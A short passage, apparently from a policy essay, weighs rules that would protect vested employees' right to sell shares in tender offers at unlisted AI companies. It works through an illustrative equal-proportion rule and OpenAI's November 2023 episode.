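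Protection for the right to sell has the most support. Hilton and colleagues asked companies for it in their principle on vested benefits, and the amendments that Gitau and Sayidali's groups have drafted would make part of it law. A stronger version, again an illustration, would stop management from choosing who can sell. An outside administrator would run each tender offer and let every vested holder sell the same proportion of their stock, regardless of what they had said about the company or where they now worked. Under this rule, if everyone eligible had tried to sell in the December 2024 SoftBank sale, each person could have sold 80% of their eligible stock, and former employees would not have had to wait behind current ones.

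Such a rule about who may sell shares would remove a quiet way of punishing critics, and it matters most at companies without a stock market listing. It would not have calmed OpenAI's staff in November 2023. They feared that Thrive would refuse to buy their shares if Altman was gone, and the rule would not have required Thrive to buy.
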